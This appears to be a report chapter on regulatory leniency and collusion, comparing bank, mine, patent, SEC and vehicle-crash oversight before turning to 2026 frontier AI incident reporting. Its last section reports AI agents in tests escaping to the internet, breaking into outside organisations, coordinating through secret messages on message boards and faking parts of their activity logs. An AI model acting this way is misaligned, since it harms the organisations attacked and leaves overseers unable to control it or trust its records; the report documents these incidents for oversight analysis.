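Banks could distort this comparison by preparing for the stricter examiner. Agarwal and colleagues found some signs that banks adjusted their accounts in the two quarters before a federal visit. If this made the banks look better, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Federal examiners could also have given a bank a lower rating because they expected state examiners to be lenient the next time, which would make federal examiners look harsher than they otherwise are. The rotation covered only banks whose latest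 rating was 1 or 2, so the results provide little evidence about how either regulator treats a bank already in trouble.

The gap between federal and state ratings could mean that state examiners were too lenient or that federal examiners were too harsh. But banks that federal examiners had rated much more severely than state examiners were more likely to get into serious trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation in the past gap was associated with a 40 percent increase in that likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues cautioned against reading such patterns as proof of cause, but the patterns do suggest that state examiners were letting real problems pass.

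### Local aims, weak staffing or capture?

Agarwal and colleagues then asked why some states were more lenient than others. Concern for the local economy had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners' ratings and the federal ones was about 50 percent wider. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones.

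They found no support for corruption or capture as explanations for leniency. Convictions of public officials, the strength of a state's integrity laws and the quality of its institutions did not explain how lenient its bank examiners were. States whose examiners more often went on to jobs in finance were stricter, the opposite of what a simple revolving-door theory predicts.

This conclusion is less secure than the finding that a gap exists, because the explanation for the gap changed between drafts of *Inconsistent Regulators* while the gap itself remained. The summary of the 2012 draft still listed capture by industry among the possible explanations for differences between states.

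The evidence on examiners' later jobs is ambiguous. Agarwal and colleagues used the share of examiners who moved into finance both as a sign of ability and as a measure of the revolving door. If able examiners are stricter and also easier to employ, a state average could hide a smaller number who won their jobs by being lenient. Nor can it show whether one examiner was lenient with one bank.

State regulators were also more lenient towards large banks, which pay them larger fees. This could be a sign of capture, but large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the regulators could equally have been protecting local jobs or struggling to assess the banks. A regulator that protects local jobs may be close to colluding, because it and the bank both gain from a soft rating, but evidence of an understanding between them is missing.

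### Coal mines under local and central oversight

In China, the same coal mines came under different regulators over time. The central government oversaw the 94 key state coal mines until March 1998, when it handed them to the provinces. In February 2001, a new central agency took back the supervision of safety. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2017) compared death rates under central and provincial oversight. The figures here come from their 2011 working paper, which covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005.

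The death rate averaged about 2.5 per million tons of coal over the whole period, and under local oversight it was higher by roughly half that average. This is weak evidence of collusion because every province switched at the same time, so anything else that happened nationwide from 1998 to 2000 could explain the difference. The provinces also took over managing the mines when the government wanted the mines to make a profit, so managers may have neglected safety without any help from an official.

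Jia and Nie therefore compared provinces by whether the vice governor in charge of safety was born there. They reasoned that illegal deals depend on trust, so a native would find them easier to make. During the years of local oversight, provinces with a native in this post had about 4 more deaths per million tons than other provinces, a difference slightly larger than the average death rate for those years. Before 1998 and after 2000, the vice governor's birthplace made no clear difference. A national slump would be unlikely to produce this pattern, since it would have affected both groups of provinces.

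A native might also care more about local jobs and tolerate risk to protect them, as the state bank examiners might have. Jia and Nie argued that natives would care more about the safety of local people, which would lower the death rate. Both effects are plausible, and birthplace alone can't distinguish bribery from loyalty to local employers. The sample was also small, though the result held when Jia and Nie dropped one province with an exceptional death rate in 1998, and when they compared the same governors over time.

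Another weakness is that deaths may have been underreported. Provinces could probably hide deaths more easily while they controlled oversight, which would make the true effect of local control larger than the measured one. But Fisman and Wang linked manipulation to the death ceilings that began in 2004, under central oversight, and this would have made those later years look safer than they were. Jia and Nie got similar results using only data from 1995 to 2000, so the ceilings can't be the whole explanation.

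Mine records can still be badly wrong. Caixin Global's *China Mine Blast Exposes Illegal Labor, Untaxed Coal Trade* (2026) reports that official records for one mine listed 124 workers underground when 247 had gone in. An unlisted worker's death would be easier to leave out of the statistics.

### Patent examiners and their later employers

An agency's overall leniency can hide large differences between its officials. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied individual decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office, using data on just over a million applications. Law firms submit most patent applications for inventors and also recruit patent examiners.

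Within each specialist group, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so an examiner can't pick out the strongest ones from a firm she likes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an examiner who later joins firm X approves 75 percent of X's applications and 66 percent of Y's. Her colleagues approve 65 percent of X's and 64 percent of Y's. X's applications may be slightly better, and she may be more generous in general, but subtracting one difference from the other removes both effects:

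(75 − 66) − (65 − 64) = 8 percentage points

After adjusting in this way for both the examiner and the firm, Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted patents at a rate about 8.5 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6 percent. Less demanding versions of the calculation gave increases of up to 17.6 percent.

The calculation could still mislead if an examiner approves a firm's applications because he admires its work, and later applies for a job there for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested for this using the universities that examiners had attended. People often take jobs near their old university, and examiners chose their university before they saw any applications. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old university, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

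Patent examiners favoured their future employers less in years when firms were hiring few examiners. They also favoured firms that might have hired them but did not. Their grant rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal area as their eventual employer. Later patents cited the patents granted to a future employer 21 to 27 percent less often than other patents, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard.

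Tabakovic and Wollmann pointed out that tacit understandings, or even social norms, would leave the same pattern in the data as an explicit bargain. A tacit understanding is enough for collusion, but a social norm of being polite to prospective employers might not be.

### Why did securities lawyers look tougher?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, also loses many lawyers to private firms. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) asked in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* whether those who left had been more lenient while at the agency. Their 2014 working paper follows 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

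deHaan and colleagues set two hypotheses against each other. If law firms want expertise, SEC lawyers should enforce the rules aggressively to develop and display it. If law firms want goodwill, the lawyers should go easy on them. The measures of toughness were the money the SEC collected, whether its lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the charges named the chief executive. Winning was not a useful measure because 93 percent of cases ended in a settlement.

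The main result supported the expertise explanation, as SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher while at the agency. A future employer at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the median, was associated with 28 percent more in damages and with increases of about 7 percent in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. But a few enforcement outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, near the agency's leadership, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff.

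More capable lawyers may be both tougher and more employable. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education and experience, but these are rough measures of ability. They also could not see investigations that ended without charges, because the SEC does not release that information. Their data would therefore miss any favour a lawyer did for a future employer's client by not bringing a case.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed, whereas Tabakovic and Wollmann compared an examiner's treatment of her future employer with her treatment of everyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official handles equal numbers of late reports from ten operators. She penalises 60 percent of the late reports from nine of them, but only 20 percent from the one that later hires her.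 Her overall rate is 56 percent, so she looks tougher than colleagues who penalise 50 percent of every operator's late reports, even though she is 30 percentage points more lenient than they are towards her future employer.

The visibility of a decision may also matter. A lawsuit is public, so an SEC lawyer can show her skill by winning large damages. Few people notice a patent approval except the firm that wanted it, which can see the examiner's name on the cover page. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, supervisors' approval of junior examiners' decisions is mostly a "rubber stamp". Few people would notice a decision not to follow up an AI incident report either, so the patent result is probably the better guide to such decisions. The SEC result is more relevant to penalties, which are easier to see.

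An official's incentive to be lenient also depends on who might hire them later. Platt (2021) found that SEC lawyers do not move to the firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, although the work overlaps and appears to pay well, so they have to impress the firms that defend companies. An official who can analyse a frontier model's logs may have even fewer potential employers besides the companies that operate these models. If evaluation companies or insurers hired more people with this skill, being strict might be safer for an official's career.

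### What can calendars, emails and forms reveal?

Documents can help explain a single decision, whereas statistical comparisons need many. Disclosure forms are the easiest to use because they contain names and dates. According to Chicago Booth Review, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 notices in five years from former SEC staff disclosing plans to represent companies before the agency. Some had filed within days of leaving. An investigator can match such notices to the agency's decisions about the same companies.

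These forms leave gaps. In a 2009 notice that deHaan and colleagues quoted, the client's name had been removed. Some departing officials also have to wait before they can represent clients. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that a former head of enforcement could not appear before the SEC for his new firm's clients for one year but could still advise his colleagues behind the scenes, which a register of appearances would not record.

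Calendars show who met whom and are most useful when read alongside the case file. If an official met an operator three days before closing its case and left no note of the meeting, an investigator has something specific to ask about. But when meetings are frequent, some will often fall just before a decision by chance. If meetings are evenly spaced, the chance that one falls in the three days before a given decision is 10 percent when they happen every 30 days and 43 percent when they happen weekly. The investigator should therefore compare these meetings with the agency's usual contact with that operator and with other operators.

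Emails can reveal a motive, as the Lake Charles inspector's message about his "good friends" nearly did. But a records request produces only emails the agency holds, and the company may have the most revealing ones. VICE's *How a Former Official Manipulated the System for His Clients* reports on internal emails from a law firm that was recruiting an SEC official. The emails suggested that the firm had considered using him to learn about a possible SEC lawsuit against the firm itself. This is an allegation in a press account, and it doesn't establish that he gave the firm anything. A request for the SEC's own emails might never have found those messages.

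An investigator can also compare a regulator's decision with the company's submission. Matching descriptions of what happened are weak evidence of leniency, because regulators often have to take the facts from the company. Matching legal reasoning is more informative, especially if the decision repeats a mistake from the submission or omits an objection that the agency's own staff raised. For example, an AI operator might write that a model's deception "posed no material increase in catastrophic risk", and the regulator's closing memo might use the same words without any analysis. The reviewer may have agreed with the operator, been too busy to write her own reasons, or done the operator a favour.

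Comparing many files can help distinguish leniency from overwork. An overworked agency will probably copy from every operator's submissions, whether they help or hurt the operator. Copying that appears only when one official closes one operator's cases is harder to attribute to workload. This comparison requires both the agency's document and the operator's submission, though, and in California an outsider might obtain an official's calendar but not the confidential incident report that prompted a meeting listed on it.

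### Sending one AI incident to several authorities

From January 2027, California, New York and Illinois will share nearly the same definition, which will in principle allow a comparison like the one between bank examiners. It will be better than bank rotation in one respect, because the authorities will judge the same event at about the same time. But the operator writes each report and may tell the authorities different things.

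A legislative committee or a group of state auditors could first set a rule for which incidents to include, such as every event that any of the three authorities heard about during the year, so that no one could pick only the embarrassing cases. The reviewers would then give each authority the same statement of facts and the same logs, and ask it to record any decision it had already made. They could compare the authorities on three outcomes.

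| Outcome | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Whether the authority treated the event as reportable, and why | Different definitions or official guidance |
| Delay | Days from receipt to the first substantive question | Workload, or a thin first report |
| Follow-up | Requests for logs, interviews and referrals to an enforcer | One authority leaving the case to another |

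Different legal definitions are the main confounder. Lawyers who don't know what each authority decided should first judge whether the facts meet each definition, and the comparison should use only incidents that meet all of the definitions or none of them. This would exclude many comparisons between California and the EU, including cases of deception without harm. A malfunction that kills one person, without any theft of the model or loss of control over it, may be reportable only in the EU, so the difference in law is enough to explain a disagreement between California and the EU about such a case.

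The three American states are easier to compare, but New York and Illinois have much shorter deadlines than California. Early reports will often be less complete, so New York may ask more questions simply because it knows less. The committee could reduce this problem by also comparing what the authorities do once all three have the same facts. It should ask whether they agreed to divide the work, because an authority that leaves a case to a neighbour may look lenient when it is only avoiding duplication.

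The bank study suggests that a regulator may be softer on employers in its own state, and many of the largest AI companies are headquartered in California. A general gap between California and New York could reflect that, or a difference in staffing, but a much larger gap for one operator would need another explanation. For example, if New York followed up 60 percent of incidents and California 40 percent, the general gap would be 20 points. If the figures for one operator were 60 and 10 percent, the gap would be 50 points, so California would be 30 points more lenient towards that operator than the general gap would predict.

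Such figures would take years to collect. Only incidents on which two authorities disagree help to show which is more lenient. If both are equally strict, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other. Five disagreements would all go the same way by chance about 6 percent of the time, and six about 3 percent. If the authorities disagreed on one incident in five, it would take about 30 incidents to produce six disagreements. Ten operators that each had one reportable incident every two years would take six years to reach that number. Tabakovic and Wollmann considered comparing American patent decisions with European and Japanese ones, but dropped the idea because such differences arose too rarely.

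Invented cases would produce results sooner. With the authorities' agreement, the committee could give their reviewers 30 written cases and randomly vary the operator named in each. If reviewers recommended less follow-up when a particular name appeared, the facts of the case would not explain the difference. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be careful, so the test would detect habitual deference better than it would detect a private understanding about a real file. The committee must label the cases clearly as tests, because a fake report sent as a real one would waste the agency's time and might be illegal.

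Outsiders could run a more limited version through the channels that the three states provide for reports from the public. A researcher could send the same account of a real, publicly known incident to all three agencies on the same day, and record when each replied and what it asked. But the sender won't see much of what an agency does with the report. An agency that never replies may have ignored it, as all three laws allow, or opened a confidential investigation.

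## What do the crash reports of automated vehicles show?

Companies that make or run automated vehicles in the United States have had to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 2021. No other mandatory reporting system for AI products appears to have run as long. NHTSA publishes most of each report and expects 9,574 reports a year, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, far more than any frontier AI regulator is likely to receive. The system has led to two disputes over reporting. One involved Cruise, which left the worst part of a crash out of its reports, and the other involves Tesla, whose chief executive held a government role while NHTSA was regulating his company.

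### The Standing General Order

On 29 June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers two kinds of system. A self-driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all of the driving, at least under some conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and controls speed, but a human must keep watching the road.

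The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It applies only to crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies to a self-driving vehicle's crash if any vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles by the fifteenth of the following month, but generally only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or the vehicle hit something. They don't have to report less serious crashes of Level 2 vehicles.

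The reporting period starts when the company receives "notice", which can come from a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a news article. An allegation is enough, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". This leaves much less room for delay than California's rule for frontier AI, under which an operator can argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. The penalty is up to $27,874 per violation per day, so one report filed 90 days late could bring a penalty of about $2.5 million. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

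Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold only three items from the public file: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative. In the narrative, they must mark the words they consider confidential and justify the claim, which NHTSA can reject.

| Version of the order | Deadline for deaths and hospital cases | Other terms |
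|---|---|---|
| June 2021, reissued in August 2021 | 24 hours | Three-year term |
| April 2023 | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days if the only trigger is an airbag or a tow |
| April 2025, in force since 16 June 2025 | Five days | No reports of Level 2 crashes that only end in a tow; one report per crash; no monthly statement when there is nothing to report |

NHTSA explained the 2025 changes by saying that its staff often took several days to follow up on a one-day report, and that most companies contacted it directly about noteworthy crashes anyway. It estimated that the companies' yearly paperwork fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

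But two of the abolished requirements also made concealment harder. A company with no new crashes had to confirm that every month, and a false statement could be used against it later. A vehicle's developer and the company running it also often had to report the same crash separately, so one company's report could reveal that the other had not reported it. NHTSA found that duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. That may be true for finding vehicle defects, but duplicates are more useful for finding missing reports.

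The order was still in place in late 2026, and its three-year term runs to April 2028. In March 2026, NHTSA sought comments on extending the federal approval it needs to collect the reports. It received 14 comments, most of them supportive, and kept the order unchanged. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* says the agency had also planned to make the order a permanent rule. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists no such rule among the agency's recent measures.

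### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging.

Before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash, more than 100 of its employees knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian, according to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired. Cruise staff played a video of the crash in those meetings, but connection problems may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed the failure to disclose the dragging on poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no proof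 that employees had intended to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, which is harder to reconcile with an innocent mistake.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the department the full video. Four authorities acted against the company.

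| Authority | Action |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 settlement in 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty and extra reporting duties, September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement to defer prosecution, November 2024 |

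The payments came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company backed by General Motors. The suspension did more damage because it stopped Cruise's driverless service in California within a month of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The evidence suggests that Cruise alone concealed what happened. The company knew facts that the regulators didn't, and officials punished it when they found out. None of the authorities kept quiet, and none is known to have received anything in exchange for silence. A colluding regulator would more likely have accepted the incomplete reports after learning about the dragging. The modest fines don't change this conclusion, because the agencies imposed them publicly and the state had already taken away the company's permits.

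When NHTSA relaxed the one-day deadline in April 2025, it relied partly on companies' habit of contacting it about serious crashes. That reasoning looks somewhat optimistic given this case, in which Cruise contacted NHTSA promptly but left out the most important fact.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla on 19 August 2025 after reviewing crash reports filed under Standing General Order 2021-01 and finding that many of the crashes had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). The agency wanted to establish the cause and scope of the delays and what Tesla had done about them (Shepardson, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*, 2025). According to NHTSA, Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem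 (Claims Journal, 2025).

In a letter of 25 September, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA lists about 120 potentially late reports and asks Tesla when it first had notice of each crash. The deadline runs from notice, not from the crash, so a report filed months later could still have been on time if a fault had stopped the car's data from reaching Tesla. Tesla's position is weaker if the data had reached its computers but nobody had processed it, because vehicle reports and information in any form count as notice under the order. NHTSA understood that Tesla had gone back through "older data" after finding that some sources had failed to identify incidents, so Tesla may have had at least some of the information all along.

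Many of the listed reports have consecutive reference numbers, which suggests that Tesla filed them in batches. Tesla could have filed a backlog after repairing its data system, or it could have held reports back and later decided to file them. NHTSA could use Tesla's internal records to tell which happened, and it asked for a dated list of system failures and the reports each one had affected.

NHTSA replaced its September letter to Tesla on 10 October and moved the deadline from 6 to 21 November. In the September letter, NHTSA had mentioned alleged crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might not have reported to NHTSA, and had told Tesla to list all such incidents since August 2021. In October, NHTSA dropped this demand and instead asked how Tesla treats complaints and lawsuits that its own data does not support, and whether any of its data sources might still be incomplete.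 NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that had killed four people, according to a newspaper article.

Dropping the list may not have been a concession to Tesla. The list would have been the most direct evidence of missing reports, but a company that had overlooked or hidden crashes was unlikely to list them all, and the revised letter was stricter in other respects. The agency's files would show who proposed the change and whether Tesla had asked for it.

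Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) listed the inquiry as open in late April 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or penalty since. If all of the roughly 120 reports were late and formed one related series, an average delay of 42 days would bring the penalty to the $139 million maximum. Cruise paid about 1 percent of that amount. A small fine for Tesla would therefore be weak evidence of favouritism, though Cruise's case involved one crash and Tesla's might involve many.

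Tesla has also kept much of its crash information from the public. In the files published through 2025, it routinely withheld the narratives as confidential, while Waymo's were mostly readable. The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for information about Tesla crashes, and Tesla told the court in 2025 that releasing it would help competitors. NHTSA still sees the full narratives, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking how it responded. The order allows confidentiality claims but tells companies to limit them to specific words, so withholding a whole narrative needs a good justification. If NHTSA had accepted such claims from Tesla and rejected similar ones from other companies, that would be evidence of leniency.

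### Musk's two roles

Elon Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, from January to May 2025 while also running Tesla. In December 2024, Reuters had reported that Trump's transition team recommended abolishing the crash-reporting requirement. According to the report, Tesla considered the requirement unfair because the company collected better crash data than its competitors and so appeared to have more crashes. A trade group for most of the other large carmakers had also criticised the requirement.

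Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the April 2025 amendment to NHTSA's order as preserving its basic structure but significantly easing some obligations. Tesla has a large fleet of Level 2 vehicles, so it probably gained from the exemption for Level 2 crashes that result only in a tow. The other changes helped its competitors as well, including companies that run robotaxis.

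The administration also cut NHTSA's staff. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that the agency had lost about 4 percent of its employees, including specialists in automated driving. NHTSA called the cuts modest and said it had kept the positions critical to its mission. The White House said Musk would excuse himself if his government work on contracts and funding created a conflict of interest. That promise did not clearly cover a rule that affected his company's crash reports.

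Each of these facts has a plausible explanation other than collusion.

| Fact | Main rival explanation | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to abolish the order | A general policy of deregulation | Records of who proposed it and why |
| Easier terms in 2025 | A cooperative policy, published and open to all companies | Drafts, and changes that only Tesla requested |
| Staff cuts | Lack of staff, which should slow work on every company | Delays at Tesla compared with delays elsewhere |
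| Withheld narratives | A law that permits some confidentiality | NHTSA's rulings on other companies' claims |
| No known outcome of the inquiry | Complicated facts or too few investigators | Time taken in similar inquiries |

Musk had a conflict of interest even if no official ever treated Tesla differently, because he had influence over the government that regulated his company, and officials could reasonably have worried about their jobs. To prove leniency, an investigator would have to find a decision that would have gone the other way for another company. The timing of the late-report inquiry is ambiguous evidence of leniency. NHTSA opened it less than three months after Musk left the government, perhaps because officials then felt freer to act or because the delayed reports had only recently accumulated.

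NHTSA has closed some of its other Tesla investigations and escalated another. In 2026, it closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 vehicles, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). It also closed an investigation into a feature that moves parked cars by remote control, after software fixes and with no injuries reported. But in March it had moved its investigation of Full Self-Driving to a stage that typically precedes a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

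The agency was also quick to question Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. It opened an inquiry on 3 September, the day the vehicle entered commercial service (NHTSA, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*). *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that within two weeks the agency had ordered Tesla to prove under oath that the vehicle met federal standards. An agency that was protecting Tesla across the board would probably not have done this. NHTSA could still be lenient about late paperwork, which attracts less attention than a new vehicle.

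NHTSA has its own interest in the success of automated driving. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes several steps the agency took in July 2026 to speed up deployment, including the first commercial exemption for robotaxis, which went to Zoox, a competitor of Tesla. This open policy of favouring the industry could make officials reluctant to publicise crashes, but it does not suggest a private understanding with one company.

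### Why crash counts do not rank companies

Tesla's complaint about its competitors' data has some merit. In NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reported Level 2 crashes, or 70 percent. But it also had far more cars with Level 2 systems on the road than most carmakers, and its cars could send crash data to the company automatically. A carmaker whose vehicles don't send this data may learn of a crash only when a customer complains, and it doesn't have to report crashes it hasn't heard about.

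Suppose two carmakers each have 200 crashes that they would have to report if they knew about them. The first detects 90 percent of its crashes through its vehicles' data connections, and the second learns of 20 percent from customers. They report 180 and 40 crashes, so the first looks 4.5 times as dangerous although neither has hidden anything. If the first company's cars also drove three times as many miles with the system engaged, its true crash rate would be one-third of the second's. The order doesn't require companies to report those miles, so analysts can't adjust for them using the public file alone.

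Comparing crash reports from Tesla customers' cars with those from Waymo's robotaxis is even less reliable. Waymo must report many minor collisions that a Level 2 manufacturer can leave out, and it monitors its fleet closely. NHTSA has also found that companies recorded some self-driving systems as Level 2 and the reverse, and in 2026 it was still working with them to correct the entries.

Police records are an independent but incomplete measure of crashes. NHTSA has estimated that about 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes in the United States are not reported to the police. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's reported crashes over 56.7 million miles with human crash rates based largely on police data. They found that Waymo had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Such studies measure safety and take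 the company's reports as given, so any missing reports would make Waymo look safer than it is.

Insurance claims offer a better check because injured people have a reason to file them whatever the company tells NHTSA. In a 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues counted nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Human drivers would be expected to generate 78 property-damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. If Waymo had been hiding large numbers of injury crashes for which it was liable, more claims should have appeared. But Waymo employees helped write the study, and it did not match individual claims with reports to NHTSA, so it can't show how many reports were missing.

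State records could serve as another list. California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles, and an analyst could match those reports with the federal ones. But the requirement does not cover crashes of customers' cars under Level 2 systems, and police officers often cannot tell whether such a system was engaged. For Tesla, complaints and lawsuits are therefore probably the most useful second list.

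NHTSA already has part of that list. The agency began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2025, and in a later letter to the company it cited 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports under the order. The complaints can outnumber the reports without any being missing, because a car that runs a red light without hitting anything can prompt a complaint but is not a reportable crash. An investigator would have to pick out the complaints that describe a reportable crash, establish when Tesla had notice of each, and look for the matching reports.

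## What do the frontier AI incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own by running programs and using the internet) escaped from tests at several companies and broke into the computers of outside organisations. These incidents were the first real test of the reporting rules for frontier AI. By early December, nobody appeared to have published evidence of collusion between a regulator and an operator over any of them, but it couldn't be ruled out because most of the files that would show what officials knew are confidential. The most lenient official decision was California's conclusion that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was not reportable. A narrow law explains that decision better than collusion does, although one part of the legal definition leaves some doubt.

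### Who knew what, and when

The Hugging Face breach began in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and then attacked Hugging Face, apparently for information that would help them on the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where other agents had left secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this finding the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

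If the breach was reportable, California gave OpenAI fifteen days from discovery to report it. If OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, and if that activity was already a reportable incident, the deadline passed before the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that European Commission officials said the next day that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public. The regulator therefore briefly knew about the incidents when the public did not, which is when collusion would be most useful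 to both sides. For OpenAI, this period probably lasted about a day, unless the company shared its suspicions before 20 July.

The German case is less clear. From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a collaborative site for software developers, as a message board. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), four researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Reuters linked the activity to OpenAI on 4 September. By 7 September, a Commission spokesman had confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but he declined to say when it arrived.

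That date would help explain the silence. If the report arrived in July, the Commission knew about the wiki weeks before the press did, although its confidentiality rules could account for its not saying so. If it arrived after 4 September, OpenAI told the regulator only after journalists had exposed the incident, which would suggest concealment or ignorance by the company. The Commission could settle this by disclosing the date and nothing else in the report.

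One of OpenAI's agents breached a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to an inbox for general enquiries. OpenAI later apologised and said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. Collusion can't explain the delay, because the authorities had not yet been told about the breach. If the email then went unread, that was most likely because nobody expected news of a breach in that inbox.

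| Incident | When it happened | When the operator told an authority | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | European Commission, by 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | European Commission, by 30 July | 30 July |
| German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | European Commission, by 7 September | 4 September, from Reuters |
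| Medicare portal | Before late September | Australian government, a month after OpenAI's discovery | By 23 September |

In a similar incident, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. As with the German wiki, the public learned of the incident because of journalists.

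### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach in late August. They could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. Mission Local reports that the company restricted them to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. At its request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The investigation also didn't cover whether OpenAI had acted appropriately given what it knew and when.

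Those facts would show whether a report was late. The irregular activity in May falls outside the 18 days, as do 46 of the 53 days on which agents were using the German wiki. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. He said it was an "open question" what the company knew and when.

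METR also relied on OpenAI for about $400,000 in free credits for the company's models, and the model it used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). This doesn't appear to have softened the findings, since METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The restrictions on scope are the larger problem, because a company that had ignored warnings in May could have accepted the same investigation and faced no finding on that point.

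### Was California right that the breach "did not meet the threshold"?

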